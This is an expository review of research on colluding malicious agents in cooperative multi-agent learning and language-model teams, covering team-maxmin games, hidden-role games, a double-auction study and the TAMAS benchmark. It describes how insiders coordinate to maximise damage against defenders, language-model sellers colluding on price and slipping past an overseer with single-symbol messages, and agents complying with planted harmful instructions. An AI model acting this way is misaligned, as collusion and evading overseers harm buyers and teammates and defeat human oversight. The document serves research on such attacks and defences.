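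Suppose two insiders each pick one of two doors while a defender guards one. The insiders do damage 1 if they pick the same door and the defender guards the other, and 0 otherwise. The defender may know how the insiders choose but has to pick a door without seeing their choices.

If the insiders choose independently, let p and q be their probabilities of picking the left door. The average damage is pq if the defender guards the right door and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the defender guards the left. The defender will guard whichever door makes the damage smaller, so the most the insiders can guarantee is

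$$\max_{p,q}\ \min\{\,pq,\ (1-p)(1-q)\,\}=0.25$$

They achieve this if each tosses a fair coin. They cannot do better, because the product of the two averages is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is never more than 1/16, so the smaller average is never more than 1/4. The two fair coins are a team-maxmin equilibrium, a concept from von Stengel and Koller's *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). Team members agree beforehand on the probabilities that protect them best against the worst response, but each draws independently.

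Suppose the insiders toss one coin and both follow it. They always pick the same door, and a defender who cannot see the coin guards the other door half the time, so the damage rises to 0.5. It cannot rise further, because a defender who also tosses a coin stops at least half of all attempts. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Celli, Bongo and colleagues, 2019) uses an equivalent game and calls the result a team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device. The device can be a shared list of random numbers, which the two insiders can follow without exchanging messages.

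Players who do not plan together at all may do worse than 0.25. If both insiders go to the door that the defender guards, the damage is 0, and neither can improve it by moving alone, because they would then stand at different doors. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) uses a case of this kind to show that a group can settle on a Nash equilibrium far worse than what it could guarantee as a team. In this game, agreeing on probabilities can raise the damage from 0 to 0.25, and sharing the coin raises it to 0.5.

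Basilico and colleagues also work out how much shared randomness can help in general. In their example, a team of k members succeeds only if every member picks the same one of m options as the opponent. With two members and two options, this is the two-door game, if the opponent's pick is the door it leaves unguarded. Members who share a random choice can guarantee a success rate of 1/m, while members who choose independently can guarantee only 1/mᵏ. They prove that the ratio between the two, mᵏ⁻¹, is the largest possible in any game with m options per player and no negative payoffs. The proof turns any coordinated plan into an independent one. One member keeps its planned probabilities, and each of the others chooses evenly among the options that the plan gave it. Every combination in the plan then occurs with at least 1/mᵏ⁻¹ of its planned probability. For two insiders with two options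 each, a shared coin can therefore at most double the guaranteed damage, as it does in the two-door game.

The gain was much smaller in randomly generated games. In the larger ones, teams of two that shared their randomness could guarantee only about 1.15 times as much as teams that didn't. Games based on Bertrand oligopoly, a model of firms that compete on price, were the exception, because shared randomness seemed to matter more in them as the number of options grew.

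Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, extended the analysis to games with several moves, in which players can also exchange information during play. One example includes a "spy", a team member who observes the opponent's move but has no choice to make. In the two-door game, the spy would be a third insider who sees which door the defender guards. The damage stays at 0.5 if the spy cannot communicate, but is 1 every time if the spy can tell the others which door is free. Some insiders have a similar role in Niu and colleagues' quietest mode of attack, in which they only observe and report.

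| What the insiders do | Average damage |
|---|---|
| Settle on the guarded door without a plan | 0 |
| Agree on probabilities but choose independently | 0.25 |
| Share a coin toss | 0.5 |
| Share a coin toss and hear from a spy | 1 |

Celli and Gatti prove that a team's guaranteed result never falls when the team gains a shared plan or a communication channel. Theorem 1 in the CAMA preprint proves something similar for insiders facing a frozen team. The average gain in random games was again modest. With two team members and about 2,000 possible endings, messages during play less than doubled the guaranteed result on average, although in theory they can multiply it by more than 45.

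Messages also make the best strategy easier to compute, because a team that shares everything acts like one player. For such teams, Celli and Gatti's program solved games with more than 16,000 possible endings within an hour. When the team could only agree on a plan beforehand, the limit was a little over 2,000 endings.

### Why a frozen defender hides the gain

The shared coin helps the insiders only if the defender can respond. Suppose the defender guards the left door 60 per cent of the time and never changes. Insiders who always go to the right door do 0.6 damage on average, and no coin toss improves on that. A randomised plan's average damage is a weighted average of the damage from the fixed joint plans it mixes, so it cannot exceed the best of them. If the defender guards each door half the time, insiders who always go left do 0.5 damage on average, the same as with a coin.

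The AMI, CuDA2 and CAMA experiments cannot measure the value of shared randomness because their loyal agents had frozen policies. They could still show a gain from agreeing on the same door or from sharing observations. Coin tosses agreed in advance were useless in the earlier two-bit game for the same reason, since that game had no defender.

A defender that learns can exploit a fixed plan. Celli and colleagues trained two agents in a version of the two-door game with a payoff of 100. Under one standard method, the agents alternated between both going left and both going right, which a learning opponent could easily exploit. Another method guaranteed a payoff close to 25, the best possible without coordination. They then gave both agents the same random signal before each game. The agents learned to associate each value of this initially meaningless signal with a door, and their guaranteed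 payoff rose to nearly 50.

In another version, one door was worth 100 and the other 50. Choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average of only 25, because the opponent can guard the richer door. With three equally likely signals, the agents learned to go to the poorer door on two of them and the richer door on the third, which guarantees an average of about 33 whichever door the opponent guards.

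### Sellers that can send one another messages

Niu and colleagues say collusive attacks could occur in financial and economic systems, and cite an experiment with simulated sellers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulates a metals market in which language models act as five buyers and five sellers. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices. When a bid meets or exceeds an ask, the buyer and seller trade at the average of the two prices. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price.

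Each session lasted 30 rounds, and each agent could trade at most one lot per round. The agents were instructed to make as much profit as possible for the companies they represented. Each seller could send the other sellers one message per round in ten sessions and no messages in another ten. The instructions did not suggest using the messages to collude. Further sessions kept the messages and added an overseer, pressure to make more profit, or both.

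| Condition | Average price in $ (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit in $ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 (86.18–89.69) | 613 (385–919) |
| Messages | 90.52 (88.06–92.87) | 451 (381–521) |
| Messages and overseer | 86.24 (85.15–87.30) | 365 (258–481) |
| Messages and pressure | 96.26 (95.84–96.60) | 378 (200–593) |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | 96.16 (95.65–96.55) | 450 (326–579) |

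When the sellers could communicate, their asking prices stayed above $90 on average and grew more alike over the session. A language model that graded the sellers' private reasoning also found more signs of coordination. The effect on what buyers paid is less certain. The average price was $2.81 higher with messages, but the two intervals overlap, and by a rough calculation the difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

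The sellers' total profit was lower with messages, although this difference could easily be chance. It seems to have fallen because they sold fewer lots. Dividing total profit by profit per lot gives roughly 79 lots sold per session without messages and 43 with them, out of a possible 150. By the same estimate, the buyers' combined gains fell from about $980 to $410, and about four fifths of that loss came from trades that did not happen. These figures are approximate because the published price is an average over rounds rather than lots.

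The messages probably helped the sellers more with planning than with information. Every seller could already see all current bids and asks, the recent history of both, and past trades. All the sellers had the same costs, so they had little to tell one another except what they intended to do. In the simulated fraud of the previous section, by contrast, each fraudster had conversations that the others could not see.

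The overseer graded the sellers' messages for collusion. After giving the worst grade, it limited all messages to five characters. Some sellers kept communicating with single symbols, such as a downward arrow for lower prices, but their prices varied more, and the average fell below the competitive level. When a note presented as coming from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that did not maintain healthy profit margins, the average price rose by $5.74, about twice the difference that messages had made. Under this threat, the overseer hardly affected prices.

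Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that pressure may have made each seller less willing to lower its price, even without collusion. High prices alone are therefore weak evidence of a common plan. The experiment did not include the same pressure with the message channel closed, which would have helped separate the two explanations. It also used only two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025.

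### Why colluding sellers are not insiders

Niu and colleagues count both such markets and social-bot networks as c-MARL systems, but the auction has no shared reward. A trade at $95 earns the seller $15 and the buyer $5, while a trade at $85 earns the seller $5 and the buyer $15, so a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. The colluding sellers pursue the goal their companies gave them and do not betray a team. Their collusion harms the buyers, who had never learned to rely on the sellers' help.

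If the sellers formed a cartel and pooled their profits, the cartel would be a cooperative team. A seller that secretly undercut the agreed price would be its malicious member, and the buyers would benefit.

A researcher could define a shared reward as the combined gains of buyers and sellers, which are $20 for every lot traded. Messages reduced this total from about $1,590 to $860 per session, by the estimates above. However, none of the agents was trying to maximise it, so the drop measures how much worse the market worked rather than how much some members sabotaged a task the others were trying to do.

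A jointly managed resource fits the c-MARL model better. Niu and colleagues mention energy dispatch, which means deciding which power sources to use and when, as an existing application of c-MARL. In a hypothetical example, ten batteries support a local grid during four evening hours. Any nine can meet demand, and the batteries' shared reward falls whenever there is a shortage. One insider withholding its power would not cause a shortage, but two doing so in the same hour would. If each can withhold power for only one hour per evening without looking suspicious, two insiders would cause a shortage on an average of one evening in four by choosing their hours at random, and every evening by agreeing on the hour beforehand.

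The grid's operator might respond by arranging backup power for one of the four hours. If the insiders always used the same agreed hour, their plan would stop working as soon as the operator noticed it. Insiders that shared a secret random choice of hour could still cause a shortage on 75 per cent of evenings, while insiders that chose independently could guarantee no more than 25 per cent. Sharing observations would also help the insiders if demand varied and each battery could measure only part of it.

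A group that pools its bids also fits the cooperative team setting well. Small power producers, for example, might sell their output jointly and split the profit, so they all gain or lose together. Two members could then collude by overstating what they can deliver, leaving the whole group to pay the penalty.

### Traitors in hidden-role games

Some party games resemble the insider problem more closely than a market does. In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and know one another, while the other players know only their own role. Each night the mafia privately agrees on a player to eliminate, and each day all the players vote to eliminate a suspect. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang et al., 2023) gives a general theory of such games, which also include The Resistance and its variant Avalon. The loyal players share a goal, as a c-MARL team does, but they know there are traitors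 among them and can plan for it.

In one of the paper's examples, private communication helps the loyal players. Five players, one of them a traitor, each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the loyal players win only if all five choices match. Without communication, the loyal players can guarantee at most a 1/16 chance of winning, by choosing at random. Public discussion does not help, because the traitor hears everything and can pick the bit that the others are less likely to choose. Private messages raise the loyal players' chance to 1/6.

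One strategy that achieves 1/6 uses a trusted mediator, who secretly picks a random bit and then one of six arrangements with equal probability. In one arrangement, all five players receive that bit. In each of the others, a different player receives the opposite bit. The loyal players choose the bit they received, and the traitor sees only its own. If the traitor also chooses the bit it received, all five match only when everyone received the same bit. If it chooses the opposite bit, they match only when it was the odd one out. Either way, the probability of a match is 1/6. The players can use cryptographic protocols to simulate the mediator through private messages, as long as fewer than half of them are traitors. The CAMA tests with four insiders among eight Marines would not have met this condition.

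Loyal players can also benefit from something like the insiders' shared coin. In another of the paper's examples, two loyal players and a traitor elect one of themselves, and the loyal side wins if the elected player is loyal. If the two loyal players hold identical cards, they can win at most two thirds of the time, because the traitor can pretend to hold the same card. Now suppose one loyal card is marked A and the other B, and all three players announce their letters. If the traitor claims A, the only player who claimed B must be loyal, and the same reasoning applies if the traitor claims B. The loyal side can then win every time by electing that player, even though the traitor hears the announcements.

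The number of traitors matters partly because a larger group is harder to identify. Carminati and colleagues calculate how much keeping the roles secret can hurt the loyal side. In the worst case, which is more extreme than most games, the loyal players must guess the complete list of traitors at the start and win only if they are right. Among eight players, there are 8 possible lists with one traitor, 28 with two and 56 with three. Secrecy can therefore reduce the loyal side's result to as little as 1/8, 1/28 or 1/56 of what it would be if everyone knew the roles. This loss comes from the loyal players' uncertainty and can occur even if the traitors agree on nothing.

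Information can also offset the traitors' advantage. In some versions of Mafia, one or more loyal players are detectives with special abilities for finding the mafia. *Mafia* (Braverman et al., 2006) finds that once the loyal side learns about as fast as the players act, the mafia needs a roughly constant share of the group to have comparable odds of winning. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) points out that this analysis considered specific strategies without proving them optimal, so its results are only bounds.

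Carminati and colleagues study coordination among the traitors by comparing two versions of the same game. In one, each traitor acts on its own observations. In the other, a single controller sees everything the traitors see and makes all their choices. They found that the controller gave the traitors no advantage in Avalon with five or six players. The traitors in such games already know nearly everything relevant, so they have little to gain by pooling their observations. Private messages can change this, because a traitor posing as a loyal player may receive messages that its accomplices do not. A channel that helps the loyal players coordinate may therefore also give the traitors information to share.

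The theory assumes that the traitors know the loyal players' strategy and choose the best response to it, much as CAMA's insiders trained against a frozen team. Carminati and colleagues show that this order is essential, because if the traitors had to fix their behaviour first, the loyal players could adopt a passphrase the traitors did not know and expose them in the first round. The operators of a robot team might similarly add a new passphrase to the loyal software after an attacker had finished training its insiders. This would work only if the attacker could not read the passphrase from a hijacked robot.

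## Why most studies assume a single attacker

Mafia and Avalon normally have several traitors, and theorists have analysed such groups since at least 2006. Research on c-MARL tends to treat them as new. In March 2026, Niu and colleagues wrote that the field "still lacks systematic studies on collusive adversarial attacks". In 2025, Lee and colleagues complained in the Wolfpack paper that existing attackers "typically target only a single agent per attack". These are different complaints, and earlier work contradicts parts of both.

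### What the two complaints claim

Niu and colleagues say they are the first to propose their three modes of attack, which is hard to dispute because they defined the modes themselves. They also say that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has systematically studied collusive attacks in c-MARL. In their review of earlier work, they make the stronger claim that existing studies focus on attacks by a single agent and do not model collusion among several.

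This last version has little support. The review lists four works on adversarial policies, but three concern outside opponents and only AMI puts an attacker inside a cooperative team. Niu and colleagues cite only AMI for their claim that most studies use a single adversary.

Lee and colleagues object that an attacker usually disturbs one team member at a time and that its successive attacks are unrelated. Their objection is not about the number of attackers, since a single outsider can disturb a whole team if it can alter what the agents observe or the rewards they receive. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, one outsider steers every agent towards a policy the outsider chooses. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on multi-agent learning, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) even criticise two defences for assuming that an attacker disturbs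 all the agents at once.

Lee and colleagues write that earlier methods "often" target one agent, and one of the methods they name is RADAR, the adversarial value decomposition of Phan and colleagues. RADAR is a poor example because it trains teams against a varying number of antagonists, but it doesn't refute a claim about what such methods often do.

### Earlier groups of malicious members

At least four lines of work before CAMA allowed several members of a learning team to cause harm.

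| Work | Harmful members | Number | How they coordinate | Observations shared while acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues (2021) | Antagonists | Varies by episode | Train as a team | Normally not |
| Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) | Byzantine agents | Limited per neighbourhood | In any way they like | Allowed, but not measured |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | Traitors | 1 to 3 | Train together | No channel described |
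| Lee and colleagues (2025) | Members under outside control | One, then a group | One controller directs them | The controller sees everything |
| Niu and colleagues (2026) | Malicious agents | 2 to 4 | Train together | Yes |

The broad claim is wrong because Chen and colleagues posted CuDA2, which trains up to three traitors towards the same reward, 21 months before the CAMA preprint.

Earlier work lacked a way to tell how much the coordination mattered. The CuDA2 experiments included no separately trained traitors, the Byzantine guarantees do not measure what collusion adds, and one outside controller directed all of Wolfpack's targets.

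CAMA appears to be the first c-MARL study in which insiders exchange observations while they act, and the first to compare them with an equal number of insiders that do not. The preprint does not make clear whether the insiders that did not exchange observations had trained together, so c-MARL still seems to lack a clean comparison of insiders trained jointly with an equal number trained separately.

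Outside c-MARL, Carminati and colleagues (2023) had already made similar comparisons for Avalon, and Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had done so for simulated fraud.

### What the surveys can count

The most recent surveys do not record the number of attackers in each study, so they cannot show how common the single attacker is. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, sorts attacks by what they alter (states, actions, rewards or the model itself) and by their target, but not by the number of attackers.

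Standen and colleagues come closest, because their survey covers multi-agent learning in particular. Its journal version, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. For the preprint, they collected 350 papers, mostly from ten large conferences, and kept 57 that test attacks on trained agents or defences against such attacks. They record what the attacker can alter, its knowledge and its goal, but not the number of attackers. They name attacks against multiple agents as a major research direction, but they mean attacks with multiple targets.

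Going by their descriptions, eight of the 57 papers study attackers that use only their own legal actions or messages, which is roughly what a policy-level attack is. In five of these, the listed attacks target agents that do not belong to a cooperative team. Of the other three, one adds an adversarial agent to a team that communicates, another has an adversary mislead a group of cooperating sensors, and the third attacks QMIX teams with "Antagonists", Phan and colleagues' term for malicious team members.

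The survey describes a single adversary in two of the three relevant papers and uses the plural for the third. Three papers are too few to show what most studies assume. The tally also leaves out AMI, whose first version dates from the same month as the survey's preprint or later. The small count does show how little work there was, and Standen and colleagues conclude that they found few attacks and defences for multi-agent reinforcement learning.

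Some recent work still concentrates on one agent. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies attacks on the messages that agents send one another, with a single victim. Its rules for choosing the victim, the message and the moment made the attack more effective in half of the thirty scenarios tested.

### Reasons that researchers give

Researchers who explain why they use a single attacker most often cite stealth. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* limits itself to one agent for that reason. Peng and colleagues, who used several attackers, warn that too many could expose the attack.

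Li and colleagues offer a different explanation in their work on the Bayesian-game defence, where they call control of several agents a "straightforward" extension. If that were true, adding a second attacker to a study would take effort and teach researchers little. However, the extension is straightforward only to write down, because a defence built for at most one traitor needs a different model, not just new settings, to cope with two.

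Standen and colleagues give a scientific reason to study attacks on a single target. They expect an attack on one agent can set off a cascade through the whole team, much as a few people can have undue influence in a social network, and they call measuring this effect a very important research problem. They add that an agent's influence changes during an episode, so the best target at the start may not be the best one later. Such a cascade would be harder to trace to its source if an experimenter disturbed several agents at once.

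### Reasons that can only be inferred

Research on attacks against teams grew out of work on two-player games. Niu and colleagues begin their account of policy-level attacks with the work of Gleave and colleagues, and AMI also builds on that work. In a two-player game, the attacking side has only one player, so there is no accomplice to consider. Researchers probably carried this set-up over to teams without much thought, though none of them says so.

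The standard mathematical models may also have encouraged researchers to assume a single attacker. According to Standen and colleagues, the most common model in studies of attacks on deep reinforcement learning is the ordinary Markov decision process, which has one decision-maker and no adversary. They also argue that a Dec-POMDP cannot represent an attacker, because all its agents receive the same reward. They recommend a partially observable stochastic game instead, which gives each agent its own reward.

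This objection does not apply to a frozen team, whose insiders face a Dec-POMDP of their own. A single insider faces only an ordinary one-agent learning problem, which any standard algorithm can handle. Researchers who choose the easiest way to train an attack on a frozen team therefore end up with one attacker.

Another possible reason is that "one traitor can ruin a team of ten" makes a more alarming headline than "four traitors can", because the attacker needs less. Figura and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues both proved how much harm can come through one agent, and Andam and colleagues cite a work whose title begins *One4All: Manipulate one agent*. These titles and theorems show that researchers value such results, but not that anyone left out a second attacker to keep the message simple.

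The small teams in the benchmarks are probably another reason, though a weaker one than might be expected. Two of the six maps in the Wolfpack experiments have teams of three, where two insiders would outnumber the one loyal member. Insiders remain a minority if there are at most two in a team of five, three in a team of eight, or four in a team of nine or ten. CAMA's largest group on 8m was half the team, which makes it doubtful that the experiment still concerns a team with traitors in it. But most of these maps have room for two insiders, and SMAC also includes a map on which 27 Marines fight 30. Team size could therefore explain why experiments stop at three or four attackers, but not why so many stop at one.

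### The cost of a second attacker

Training several attackers is harder in theory as well as in practice. With 13 options for each soldier on 8m, two insiders have 169 joint actions and four have 28,561. An even greater difficulty is that each insider must act on its own observations without knowing what the others have seen. Theorists have shown that finding the best policies for two or more such agents over a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, which means it provably takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. The same problem for one agent is PSPACE-complete, which is also hard, but most theorists believe it is easier. Adding a second attacker changes the complexity class, but adding a third does not. Insiders that pool all their observations can avoid this change because they can plan as one agent.

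An experimenter with several insiders must also decide which team members to make malicious. A team of ten has 10 possible single insiders, 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four. Training one attack on all 210 groups of four with five random seeds would take 1,050 runs. In the AMI tests, Li and colleagues avoided this choice by always taking over the first agent.

Symmetry leaves far fewer combinations of attackers to test, though. The MMM team has seven Marines, two Marauders and one Medivac, so if units of the same type count as interchangeable, there are only five kinds of pair and six kinds of trio. Units of the same type are not quite interchangeable, because they start in different places, but testing one example of each kind would be a reasonable start.

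The computation required has not stopped researchers who wanted to study groups of attackers. Niu and colleagues tested eight attacks in twelve settings with five seeds each, for a total of 480 results. No study discussed here gives computation as the reason for using a single attacker, so this explanation is a guess, and it is more plausible for 2019 than for 2026.

### Separate vocabularies

Researchers have called malicious team members antagonists, traitors, Byzantine agents, adversaries and compromised agents, depending on their research tradition. A search for one of these terms can easily miss papers that use another. The review of adversarial policies by Niu and colleagues does not mention CuDA2, RADAR or any of the Byzantine literature.

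Even a careful search can leave out relevant papers, as the one by Standen and colleagues shows. They looked for papers whose descriptions combined words for multi-agent learning with "adversarial" or "attack". *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) cites a 2020 paper, "Toward resilient multi-agent actor-critic algorithms for distributed reinforcement learning", which has neither word in its title. It also cites a paper by Figura and colleagues on consensus-based learning, which has both. But the Figura paper appeared at the American Control Conference, and the ten conferences that Standen and colleagues searched were in machine learning, data mining and computer security. They also followed citations from three well-known papers, which might have led them to the Figura paper, but they would still have had to exclude it because they only wanted attacks on agents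 that had finished training.

That exclusion is defensible, since an attack on learning differs from an attack on a trained team. But as a side effect, it removed the part of the field where several attackers had been the usual assumption for years.

Byzantine research has continued separately. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) studies attacks on the links between agents and tests its method on robots that must hold a formation. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (August 2026) suggests that the traditions are beginning to connect, since it cites AMI, Wolfpack and RADAR alongside work on Byzantine-robust distributed learning.

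The vocabularies differ, and this seems to have made collusion look less studied than it was. This is an inference, but the omissions in the CAMA preprint are hard to explain otherwise, unless its authors knew the earlier work and thought it irrelevant.

### The case for starting with one attacker

One good reason to study a single attacker first is that measuring the effect of adding a second requires knowing how much harm one does alone. CAMA lacks this single-attacker measurement.

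A single attacker also needs the least access, and its results are easier to interpret because they can't depend on attackers sharing a plan or information.

A defence that fails against one malicious agent will also fail against two using their best strategy, because the second can behave like a loyal team member while the first attacks. It therefore makes sense to address the simpler case of a single attacker first.

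A single-attacker test can show that a team is vulnerable, but passing it is little evidence that the team could withstand two attackers working together. For example, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end looks safe in a test with one attacker, but fails against two who agree to push the mean in the same direction. Researchers who test only one attacker should therefore not describe a team as robust to malicious members in general.

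### Colluding agents in tests of language-model teams

Collusion has become one of several standard threats in tests of teams built from language models. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with six kinds of attack, including "colluding agents". It covers education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with a team of four agents in each field. Each agent has a different job. The legal team, for instance, has one agent each for research, case analysis, drafting documents and checking compliance. Each attack has ten test cases per field, which gives 50 cases of collusion.

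These agents do not learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward, so this is not c-MARL. The structure is similar, though, because some members of a team with a common task work against it. Kavathekar and colleagues create colluders by instructing two of the four agents, in their standing prompts, to cooperate towards a harmful goal. Each colluder has a tool that simulates a harmful action, and the attack counts as successful only if both use their tools.

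The tests used ten language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1-32B, and several ways of organising the team. In Magentic-One, a lead agent plans the work and assigns it. In Round Robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and in Swarm, each agent decides who goes next. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the published results. For comparison, it includes the benchmark's Byzantine attack, in which one agent produces false or useless output.

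| Organisation of the team | Both colluders succeed (%) | At least one colluder uses its tool (%) | One Byzantine agent succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 4.2 | 21.6 | 43.6 |
| Round Robin | 13.0 | 34.2 | 47.4 |
| Swarm | 2.8 | 22.2 | 47.4 |

Kavathekar and colleagues report a success rate of 2 to 16 per cent for collusion, but their detailed results range from 0 to 34 per cent, depending on the model and how the team was organised. The 34 per cent figure, for Llama-3.1-8B in Round Robin, is probably unreliable, because they also report that at least one colluder used its tool in only 20 per cent of those cases, so both cannot have done so more often. Part of the discrepancy may come from the grading, because a language model judged whether the collusion had succeeded, and its verdicts on collusion agreed well but not perfectly with human ones (an F1 score of 90 per cent).

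In nearly all the failures, the agents went along with the plan but did not complete it, either because their coordination broke down or because one of them never used its tool. No model refused to carry out the harmful instructions in more than 6 per cent of cases in these three set-ups, so the low success rates do not mean that the agents resisted. More capable agents might complete such plans more often, and all ten models were already well behind the leading ones by late 2026.

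The Byzantine agent succeeds if the team's output is misleading or its task fails, which is much easier than getting two agents to carry out two particular actions. The table therefore does not show that one saboteur is more dangerous than two colluders. TAMAS has no test in which two agents receive the same harmful goals without being told to cooperate, so it does not measure what collusion adds.

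The figures offer some evidence that the colluders may have coordinated. In Magentic-One, each colluder used its tool in about 13 per cent of cases on average, if the two measures are consistent. If they had acted independently at that rate, both would have used their tools in about 1.7 per cent of cases, but both did in 4.2 per cent. However, some models are more compliant than others and some tasks are easier, and either difference would make the two colluders succeed together more often even if they ignored each other.

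Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a single agent that did nothing harmful itself and only tried to persuade the others to do harm. It failed with every model and in every field. AMI's insider, by contrast, did mislead some of its teammates, so a single attacker's success in a StarCraft team may be a poor guide to its success among language models.

TAMAS plants its colluders and tells them to cooperate, and CAMA trains its insiders to do harm. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of agents in an OpenAI test had acted together without being told to. Nobody had planted them as traitors, so the incident concerns how coordination can arise among agents, not how much harm a planted group can do to loyal teammates.
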